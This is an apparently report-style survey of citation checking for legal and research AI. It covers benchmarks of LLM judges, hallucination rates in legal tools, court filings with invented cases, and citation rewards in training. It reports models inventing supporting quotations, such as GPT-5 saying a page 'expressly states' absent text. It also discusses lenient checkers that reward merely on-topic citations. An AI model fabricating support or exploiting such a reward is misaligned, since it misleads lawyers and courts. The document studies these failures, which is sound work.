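How checkers rank also depends on what counts as a fake citation. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check research references, has 14 types of error. Four of them involve papers that exist, such as a real paper listed under the wrong conference. When the evaluators left those four out, 12 of 20 tool configurations changed rank. When they instead counted flags on such papers as false positives, 16 changed rank and a different configuration came first.

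An incomplete database can also make a checker accept citations it should reject. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave LLM judges answers that cited outdated internet standards, along with the title, date and abstract of both the old standard and its replacement. Each judge assessed the answers twice, once from these texts alone and once with an official-looking record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

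| Judge | From the texts alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record might be incomplete, the first three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also raised more false alarms about standards that had only been updated. With a complete record the judges caught nearly everything, but a simple lookup would have done the same. A judge is valuable for noticing what the record leaves out, and seeing the record seems to have made the judges worse at that. The test is small and doesn't involve law, but the risk carries over to any legal checker that relies on a list of overruled cases or amended statutes. CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good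 law.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the models' difficulty in detecting wrong page numbers to missing pagination. Verma removed that obstacle by giving the models the text of the cited page. They still missed many of the errors, so lack of access to the page is only part of the problem.

Verma started from real citations in US court opinions and legal briefs, about 2,000 and 750 respectively, and used only those offered as direct support for a legal rule. A model reads the paragraph with the citation marked, together with the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gives no page. It answers yes or no to whether the citation supports the claim and explains why. Verma then corrupted the citations at three levels:

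- In the easy version, the citation points to a case from an unrelated document.
- In the medium version, it points to another case that the same opinion cites elsewhere. The briefs came without their surrounding paragraphs, so this version covers only the opinions.
- In the hard version, only the page number changes. If the right page is 105, the citation might now say 112.

The test covered thirteen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. They caught 93 to 100% of the easy swaps and 74 to 93% of the medium ones, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% of those in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may be easier because they make narrower claims, but did not test this. The table gives results on the court opinions for six configurations, under the original prompt and a stricter one that Verma wrote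 later.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

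Recall alone is a poor way to choose a checker. GPT-4o had the highest recall under the original prompt, but it also flagged about a third of the good citations. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught almost as many wrong pages with far fewer false alarms. One fair method is to compare the checkers' false alarms at the same level of recall. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) did this with three checkers on scientific claims and found that a strict frontier model had no advantage over a small local model at any given level of recall.

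To find out why models accept wrong pages, Verma read GPT-5's explanations for its misses. One court opinion cites page 364 of a case about the financing of a Donald Trump casino for the rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and quoted text that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as support. A page from the right case nearly always discusses the same dispute, and often the same statute.

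Many of the paragraphs quote the case word for word. In 92% of GPT-5's misses on these paragraphs, the quotation was not on the cited page. An ordinary text search could have caught most of them if it allowed for the brackets and omissions lawyers put into quotations. It seems sensible to run such a search first and leave only paraphrased claims to a language model.

The stricter prompt tells the model to look for quoted words on the page, to judge the page rather than the case, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. With this prompt, every model caught more of the wrong pages, with recall rising by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. False alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma thinks the prompt makes models more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling good ones from bad. That explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash,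 whose false alarms tripled, much better than Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages with a one-point rise in false alarms.

These figures depend on labels that nobody checked one by one. Verma assumed that every original citation was good and every corrupted one bad. Three legal analysts each reviewed 23 citations from each collection and agreed with these labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. One analyst agreed on only 70% of the briefs. Some corrupted citations may still be good by chance, for instance when a court repeats its point on a later page, and a model that accepts one is wrongly counted as missing an error. In the 8% of GPT-5's misses where the quotation did appear on the supposedly wrong page, GPT-5 may well have been right. The false alarm rates may also be slightly too high, since some original citations are wrong, as the typing errors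 in LePhantomCite show.

Errors in the labels used to score checkers can even reverse a comparison between them. *AtomCite* (2026) tested checkers on citations to pages of scanned documents. By the automatic labels, a checker that read only the extracted text seemed better than one that looked at the page image. After two human annotators reviewed the disputed cases, the apparent advantage turned out to come from false alarms that happened to match errors in the labels.

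### Too lenient and too strict

Automatic checkers can mistake a shared topic for support when they check claims as well as page numbers. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim was supported by the decision, contradicted by it, or absent from it. Given the full decision, the models labeled 81 to 97% of the claims correctly. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims but 15.4% of the absent ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted only 3.7% of the absent claims, though it also seems to have written the test claims, which may have helped. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of the absent claims.

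Some of these errors are debatable. One decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, while the test claim describes the crime as leaving the scene of an accident with personal injury. The benchmark counts this as absent because the decision doesn't use those words, but a lawyer who knows the section might call it supported. Rashkin and colleagues faced the same question of background knowledge with the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films.

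Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong. But a simple majority vote might not help much, because on 4.65% of the claims at least four of the seven models were wrong, while the best single model was wrong on only about 3%.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) proposes a test for this weakness. The evaluator keeps the passage fixed and makes the claim slightly stronger, for example by changing "may" to "must" or "some tenants" to "all tenants". A good judge's support score should then fall.

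In other tests, judges were too strict. In the benchmark of research citations by Leung and colleagues, the eight judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. These rates are based on only about 115 supported citations, all from one long document. The judges also rejected about 86% or more of the claims that the researchers had deliberately distorted, even with the subtlest changes. In this study, a "false positive" is a bad citation that a judge accepted, while Verma uses the term for a good citation that was rejected.

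*Peerify* (2026), which deals with claims in peer reviews, supports the finding on strictness. In one part of the benchmark, every claim comes from the paper under review and so has support there. The researchers read 150 of the errors that checkers made on these claims. In 55.3% of them, the checker required too much detail and downgraded the claim to partly supported. Most of the others occurred because the search step missed the right passage. Because this part contains no unsupported claims, it could not have shown whether checkers are too lenient.

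The most encouraging result comes from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared an automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with two human annotators on 70 clinical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts, and whenever either of them disagreed with the judge, the judge was stricter. However, a short quotation is about the easiest thing for a judge to check, because the judge doesn't have to search for evidence or keep track of the point in a long document.

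Judges therefore often seem to be too lenient when a source discusses the right topic without making the point, and too strict when it makes the point in other words or leaves out a detail. A test that contains only supported claims, or only obvious errors, will miss one of these tendencies.

Agreement also depends on how many labels the judge has to choose from. *GANDR* (2026), a system for writing legal answers, has an audit step that uses four labels and matched human annotators on only 45.8% of claims, with a kappa of 0.275. The audit and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed on which label applied. For Chinese legal reports, Li and colleagues found a kappa of 0.82 between their judge and an expert, but that figure combines support with easier questions, such as whether the source exists. A builder who needs only a pass or a fail can probably trust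 a judge like GANDR's audit more than its kappa suggests, but a tool that tells a lawyer how to fix a citation needs the specific label to be right.

Newer models still have these problems. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could decline to rule for or against a claim when the evidence was mixed. In one version, the judge first listed the evidence on each side. GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled for or against 27 claims, including 18 for which it had listed evidence on the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 33 and 23. Some of those rulings may be defensible, since mixed evidence can still favour one side. But two open-weight models did this less often, so a more capable judge is not necessarily more cautious.

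### What the error rates mean for 1,000 citations

The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common bad citations are. Let b be the share of citations that are bad, r the checker's recall, and f its false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations and 5% of them are unsupported. That makes 50 bad citations and 950 good ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning, at the rates that Verma measured on court opinions, has r = 0.598 and f = 0.131:

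caught = 50 × 0.598 ≈ 30
missed = 50 − 30 = 20
good citations flagged = 950 × 0.131 ≈ 124.

The checker flags 154 citations, and only about one in five of them is bad. The recall figure applies to wrong page numbers, the hardest errors in the test. If all 50 bad citations pointed to another case from the same opinion, the checker would catch about 45, but it would still flag the same 124 good citations.

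This gives a human reviewer real but limited help. A reviewer who reads only the 154 flagged citations, instead of all 1,000, finds 30 of the 50 errors. About 2.4% of the unflagged citations are bad, compared with 5% of the full set, but that still leaves 20 errors, so a lawyer who must answer for every citation can't skip the unflagged ones. The reviewer should also check the cited page and not rely on the checker's explanation, because GPT-5 often invented supporting text. A firm with little time might prefer Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt, which would flag only about 74 citations and still catch 26 of the errors.

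In training, nobody reads the flags, and the errors go straight into the reward. If q is the share of a document's citations that are good, the average score from the checker is

score = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × (1 − r).

With GPT-5.4's rates, this comes to 0.402 + 0.467 × q. A document with 95% good citations scores about 0.85. If a model improves from 90% to 100% good citations, its score rises by less than five points, which is less than half of the actual improvement. Random errors like these mainly slow learning. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a checker that accepts any page on the right topic rewards a model as much for finding such a page as for finding the one that supports the claim.

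All these results depend on the share of citations that are bad. The table varies that share while holding GPT-5.4's error rates constant.

| Bad citations per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 130 | 4% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 124 | 19% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 105 | 53% |
| 400 | 239 | 161 | 79 | 75% |

Nearly all of the checker's flags are false alarms when a careful lawyer's brief has 10 bad citations out of 1,000. When a poor AI draft has 400 bad citations out of 1,000, three in four flags are correct, but the checker misses 161 of the bad citations.

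## How often AI tools, court filings and human authors cite wrongly

Published estimates of the share of bad citations in AI-written legal text range from about 1% to almost half. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some counted only citations to cases that don't exist, while others also counted real sources that don't support the claim. One often-quoted study graded whole answers, so a single false statement or misused source was enough to fail an answer of several hundred words.

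### Three legal research tools in spring 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation. Both companies had told customers that this technique largely prevents hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free". For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without search.

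They used 202 questions of four kinds:

- 80 asked about general points of law and included practice questions for the US bar exam.
- 70 concerned law that differs between jurisdictions or had recently changed.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

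The researchers publicly registered the questions before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. They reworded a few afterwards, but excluding those lowers the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. Together, the two judgments gave each answer one of three results.

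| Answer | Valid sources that apply | Sources that don't support it or don't apply | No sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
| Contains a false statement | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Refuses or misses the question | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |

Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is hallucinated even though "yes" is right, and Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded. If it cites nothing, it is incomplete, because the lawyer still has to find the authority.

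Under this definition, a single false statement fails an answer even if it hardly matters to the question, but a partial answer counts as correct if everything in it is true. The definition also covers more than an ordinary citation score, because a real case that says exactly what the answer claims still counts as misgrounded if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or is no longer good law.

To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions. The new grades matched the original ones for 85.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.77. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other columns and leaves out incomplete answers.

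| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% | 65% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 62% | 20% | 46% |

GPT-4, used without search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three products. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a full answer. When it did, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

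Westlaw's answers were also longer, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to go wrong. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 79% of answers without a hallucination would correspond, at Westlaw's length, to

0.79^(350/219) ≈ 0.69.

If the two tools differed only in the length of their answers, about 31% of Westlaw's answers would contain a hallucination. The actual figure was 44%, so length seems to explain a little less than half of the gap between them. Any error rate per document makes long reports look worse than short ones of the same quality.

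Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. According to Westlaw's tool, *Robers v. United States* (2014) established that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of "any part" of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool said a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The opinion contains nearly those words, but they describe an announcement by the company that ran the game. Both citations would pass a check that the case exists, and the second might also pass a support judge that looks for matching language.

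The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, and poor retrieval in 20% and 47% respectively. A hallucination could have more than one cause. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. A support check seems better suited to reasoning errors like Westlaw's, because the cited case itself often contains the evidence against the claim.

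### The dispute over the test

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) recounts the criticism of the researchers for comparing LexisNexis's main research tool with Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of how-to guides, templates and articles. In *AI on trial legal products and their intended use*, Thomson Reuters objected that it had never meant this product for researching cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its guides.

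In one of the study's examples, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She did not dissent, but the tool answered as if she had. LawSites reported that Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm, put the same question to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to that tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused. The company says it provided access shortly before the study came out, while the researchers say they got it afterwards.

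Once the researchers had access to the Westlaw tool, they ran all 202 questions on it in late May. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but the fairer one didn't support the claim that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations.

Thomson Reuters then questioned whether the test was realistic. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company said its internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In advice on evaluating legal AI, Thomson Reuters (2025) recommends test questions that match the mix an organisation handles. Magesh and colleagues accept part of this criticism and do not present their rates as an estimate for all legal queries. They chose hard questions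 on purpose because lawyers most need research help with those.

Accuracy figures of 90% and 42% for the same tool can both be right. A tool that answered 95% of easy questions accurately and 42% of hard ones would reach 90% overall if about nine in ten questions were easy. Only the vendors know the real mix. But the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, so trick questions did not cause the poor results. The tools also hallucinated often on general legal research, only slightly less than on questions about a particular place or time.

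LexisNexis disputed the researchers' definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that they had taken "a wider position" on what counts as one, and that the company's own analysis found far fewer. LexisNexis promised that its links lead to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues show that such links can be irrelevant to the question. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. They point out that a tool could meet LexisNexis's standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

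All these figures describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April of that year, too late for the test. Researchers writing in October 2026 still quote the 17% to 33% range for commercial legal tools, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the two companies' current products.

### How often models invent citations

Fabricated citations are easier to count than unsupported ones because a database search can usually show whether the cited source exists. Liu and colleagues, who built the LePhantomCite benchmark, also had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Each version had once been the default for free users, and the prompts asked for the kinds of documents in which courts had found invented citations. The researchers checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts using CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted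 a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). Citing less famous cases can't fully explain why newer models do worse, since the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases of all and still had the lowest rates.

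Small error rates per citation add up over a document. If errors were independent, a memo with 12 citations would contain at least one invented case about 14% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 56% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also write more citations per document. The experiment's rates are a minimum for bad citations because they exclude any real cases that did not support the claims.

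For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned each of 1,000 recent US court opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, and told 21 models to list the relevant authorities from memory. They then compared each list with the cases the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 6.80 out of 100.

The benchmark mainly measures how well models can reproduce a court's list of citations without search, so that result doesn't mean that the model invented 93% of its citations. A court may cite a dozen or more cases, and a good lawyer who had never seen the opinion would probably pick some different ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish invented cases from real cases that the court didn't cite, but they don't give counts for each.

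It also shows that models rarely decline to answer. In their low-scoring answers, 20 of the 21 models still named a specific case or citation more than 94% of the time. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers added an instruction not to guess. Llama 3.1 8B then declined to answer 37.3% of the time and Mistral 7B only 1.7%, and neither became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

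### How often real sources fail to support the claim

A study of Colombian law gives the clearest comparison between invented and unsupported citations. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models answer legal questions without search. For a subset of 350 questions, GPT-5.4 then acted as judge and sorted every numbered legal source the models cited, such as an article of a statute or a court ruling. Of 5,140 citations:

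- 53.2% were correct
- 45.2% pointed to a real source that did not support the claim
- 1.6% pointed to a source that does not exist.

Unsupported citations outnumbered invented ones by about 28 to 1. GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time, and Nemotron 49B only 23.1%.

GPT-5.4 was therefore grading its own answers as well as other models'. To check its grading, Manrique and colleagues had a legal expert and two students look up each source cited in a sample of answers, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. All the judge's errors in this sample were missed problems, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher than 46.8%. The judge scored GPT-5.4's answers lower on overall quality than the human graders did, which makes favouritism unlikely. But the check counted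 wrong and invented sources together, so the split between them depends more on the judge alone.

The low share of invented sources is probably partly due to how people cite statutes. A case citation has a name, a volume and a page that must fit together, so a model that guesses will usually produce a combination that doesn't exist. A statute may have hundreds of consecutively numbered articles, so a guessed number often leads to a real article about something else, and the citation is wrong but not invented. Four of the ten hardest written questions in the Colombian study asked for the right article of a single 2022 law on conciliation.

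Models also tend to choose the closest available source when the right one is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from US court opinions and asked them to pick the holding of a cited case from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 37.8% of those items, and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. Gemini answered 88.2% correctly in the original version, where the right holding was always present.

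More cautious models can avoid some of these errors, but they also miss more correct holdings. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the altered items. It answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the right holding, while the text-writing models did so in fewer than 8%. This may be a good trade-off for a legal tool, since a needless "not found" makes the lawyer search again, while a wrong citation can end up in court.

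### What a check on existence alone would report

Scoring the Colombian answers only on whether their sources exist would give them 98.4%, although only 53.2% of their citations were correct. That check would catch about 3% of the bad citations (1.6 of 46.8 percentage points). Deleting every invented source would raise the share of correct citations only to 54.1%.

A score that measured only whether sources exist would also be almost useless for comparing the models. Nemotron invented 4.9% of its sources, so it would score 95.1%, and no model could beat it by more than 4.9 points. On correct citations, GPT-5.4 leads it by 67 points.

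The ratio of 28 to 1 won't hold everywhere, because it comes from models without search in a legal system that relies mainly on statutes. Retrieval should make invented sources rarer still, because the model can copy a reference from a document it has retrieved. DeepSeek-V4's results on *OpenBioRQ* fit this pattern, with few invented sources but many that lacked full support. For a model like GPT-3.5, which invented a quarter of its case citations, checking whether the cited cases exist would catch many errors.

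Checking that cited sources exist is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, the best checkers catch almost every invented case, and a lawyer who files one risks a sanction. The check works best as a condition that every document must meet before anyone scores it, with support measured separately. Averaging the two would let a high existence score hide a low support score. In the Colombian data, a simple average of 98.4% and 53.2% is about 76%, which obscures the fact that nearly half of the citations are wrong.

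### Errors that reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. It listed 149 matters in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Demir reports 2,203 matters as of October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

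That share is far higher than the database's reputation as a list of fake cases suggests, and it is probably an underestimate. Opposing counsel can detect an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Courts may also attribute many such errors to ordinary bad lawyering without suspecting AI.

The total can't be used to work out an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. The database is also crowd-sourced (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026), so it favours places where people look for and report such cases. Of the 1,600 matters it held in June 2026, 1,116 came from the United States. Each matter counts once, whether it involves one wrong citation or dozens. In *Flycatcher*, for instance, 14 of 60 cited cases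 (23%) did not exist. People know about *Flycatcher* because its citations were so bad, so it is weak evidence about filings in general.

The rapid growth could come from more errors, more use of AI, or more people checking citations. eDiscovery Today argues that better detection is not the main cause, since it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because judges and lawyers who have learned to check citations will mostly check the brief in front of them, and few have a reason to recheck a case that ended two years ago.

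The filings show that specialised legal tools have not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of hallucination by legal research systems that use retrieval. Demir reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases are more recent than the tests by Magesh and colleagues, but they can't show whether the tools now make such errors more or less often.

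### How lawyers do without AI

Lawyers also made citation errors before they had chatbots. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 ruling, *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, that discusses a made-up citation, though they say these were rare at the time. Their checker also found several citation errors, and probably missed others, in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use.

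The best direct comparison of lawyers and AI is *VLAIR*, a study of legal research published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Six law firms helped write 200 questions about US law with reference answers, and the evaluators later dropped one faulty question. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool they liked except generative AI.

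At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cites relevant and valid law) for 40%, and appropriateness (whether it is clear enough to send to a colleague or client) for 10%.

| | Three legal AI tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where the product gave an answer | 78–81% | 80% | Below all four products |
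| Authoritativeness | 6 points above ChatGPT on average | Above the lawyers | Below all four products |
| Appropriateness | Above the lawyers | Above the lawyers | Below all four products |
| Weighted total | 74–78%, including ChatGPT | 74–78%, including the legal tools | 69% |

The four products differed more in their citations than in their accuracy. ChatGPT's answers were as accurate as those of the legal tools, but its sources were weaker. Authoritativeness makes up 40% of the total score, so the six-point gap in it changes the total by 2.4 points, more than half of the spread among the products. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searches the open web while legal tools often search only their own databases.

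Evaluators scored how strong and sufficient the sources were and did not count bad citations, so the lawyers' 69% doesn't mean that 31% of their citations were wrong. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which tended to leave out parts of the reference answer and so lost points on every criterion. They had fewer zero-scoring answers than the AI products and did better on four of the ten types of question. On one question about the law in all 50 states, both the lawyers and ChatGPT gave correct and complete answers but relied on only a handful of public sources, which a strict citation score would have penalised.

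The products tested may also look better than the market as a whole. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI invited the most widely used vendors, but those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study declined to join this one, and any participant could withdraw before publication. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Each question specified the jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder steps in finding the right authority. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

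## Turning citation checks into a training reward

Developers trained models to cite sources before automatic judges were good enough to check the citations. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers, and trained it partly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In 2022 DeepMind similarly used human preferences to train GopherCite, which supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. Later work rewarded support sentence by sentence, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn part of the reward.

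### How DR Tulu's reward works

Shao and colleagues, who first released DR Tulu in November 2025, extended this approach to whole research reports. The model's search tools return short snippets of text, each with its own label. In its answer, the model marks each claim with the labels of the snippets it relies on. The training program keeps the snippets in a store and scores the answer in four steps:

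1. It calculates V, the share of the different labels in the answer that match a snippet in the store. An answer without citations gets 0.
2. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each cited claim a recall of 1 if its snippets fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. Its recall is then 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't.
3. The judge gives each cited claim a precision of 1 if its snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. Uncited claims get 1.
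4. The program works out an F1 for each claim and averages these over the answer.

The final formula is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × V.

These measures have the same names as ALCE's but are more lenient. A partly supported claim with a relevant source gets an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The judge also scores precision on all of a claim's snippets together. For the earlier claim about notice periods, ALCE would mark the off-topic Case D as irrelevant, but DR Tulu's reward would probably give the claim full marks.

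V checks whether each label exists, which a program can do exactly by looking it up. But a matching label shows only that a search returned the snippet. V also stops contributing to learning once the model copies labels reliably. DR Tulu trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If all eight answers get the full 0.4 for their labels, the 0.4 cancels out in that comparison.

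### How DEEPRUBRIC changes the formula

*DEEPRUBRIC*, from June 2026, keeps the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the F1 calculation, but replaces V with

format validity = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1 × d + 0.2 × n).

Here v is the share of labels that match a stored source, m is the share of cited claims that are more than a few words long, and d is higher when the citations are spread evenly through the text. The value of n rises with the number of different valid citations and reaches its maximum of 1 at six. A short answer with two perfect, well-spread citations would get a citation reward of 0.95, and four more valid ones would raise it to 1.00. This discourages reports with very few sources, but it also rewards unnecessary citations.

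The judge's instructions are loose too. A claim can count as fully supported if the source backs most of the information in it, and as partly supported even if a small part contradicts the source. In law, that small part may determine who a rule covers, like the word "home" in a rule that applies only to home tenants.

The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total:

total = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching.

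The rubric is a checklist of what the report should contain. To write it, a model splits a topic into increasingly narrow sub-questions, finds documents for each, and then writes the research question and the checklist from those documents. Each checklist has seven criteria on average, and 58% of the criteria require specific facts. In a test on 750 reports, scoring with these checklists ranked the original above a copy with three to five altered facts 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for checklists that a model wrote from the question and some search results. The checklist also lowers a report's score for omissions, which the citation reward does not measure.

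### What the citation term contributed

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting one training run in two at step 650 and keeping the reward in only one copy. At step 1,300, the copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks and the copy without it averaged 61.2. They conclude that DR Tulu's rubric, which they update during training, produced most of the gains.

That conclusion seems right for the later part of training. But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the experiment shows the effect of removing it partway through, not of training without it from the start. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s ablations don't test this either, because they change the rubrics and keep the citation term.

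The main DR Tulu run offers some further evidence. Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its judge calls greatly slowed training. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation quality had dropped. The table shows scores on AstaBench's literature questions. The middle two rows come from *DEEPRUBRIC*, which evaluated DR Tulu separately.

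| DR Tulu checkpoint | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Step 1,900 | Still off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Final model, about step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in citations came by step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the reward off, both citation scores fell while the content score rose. These changes are small and could be noise, but they fit the drop that Shao and colleagues noticed. The citation term probably helps a model learn to cite and keeps its citations from getting worse afterwards, without doing much for the rest of the report.

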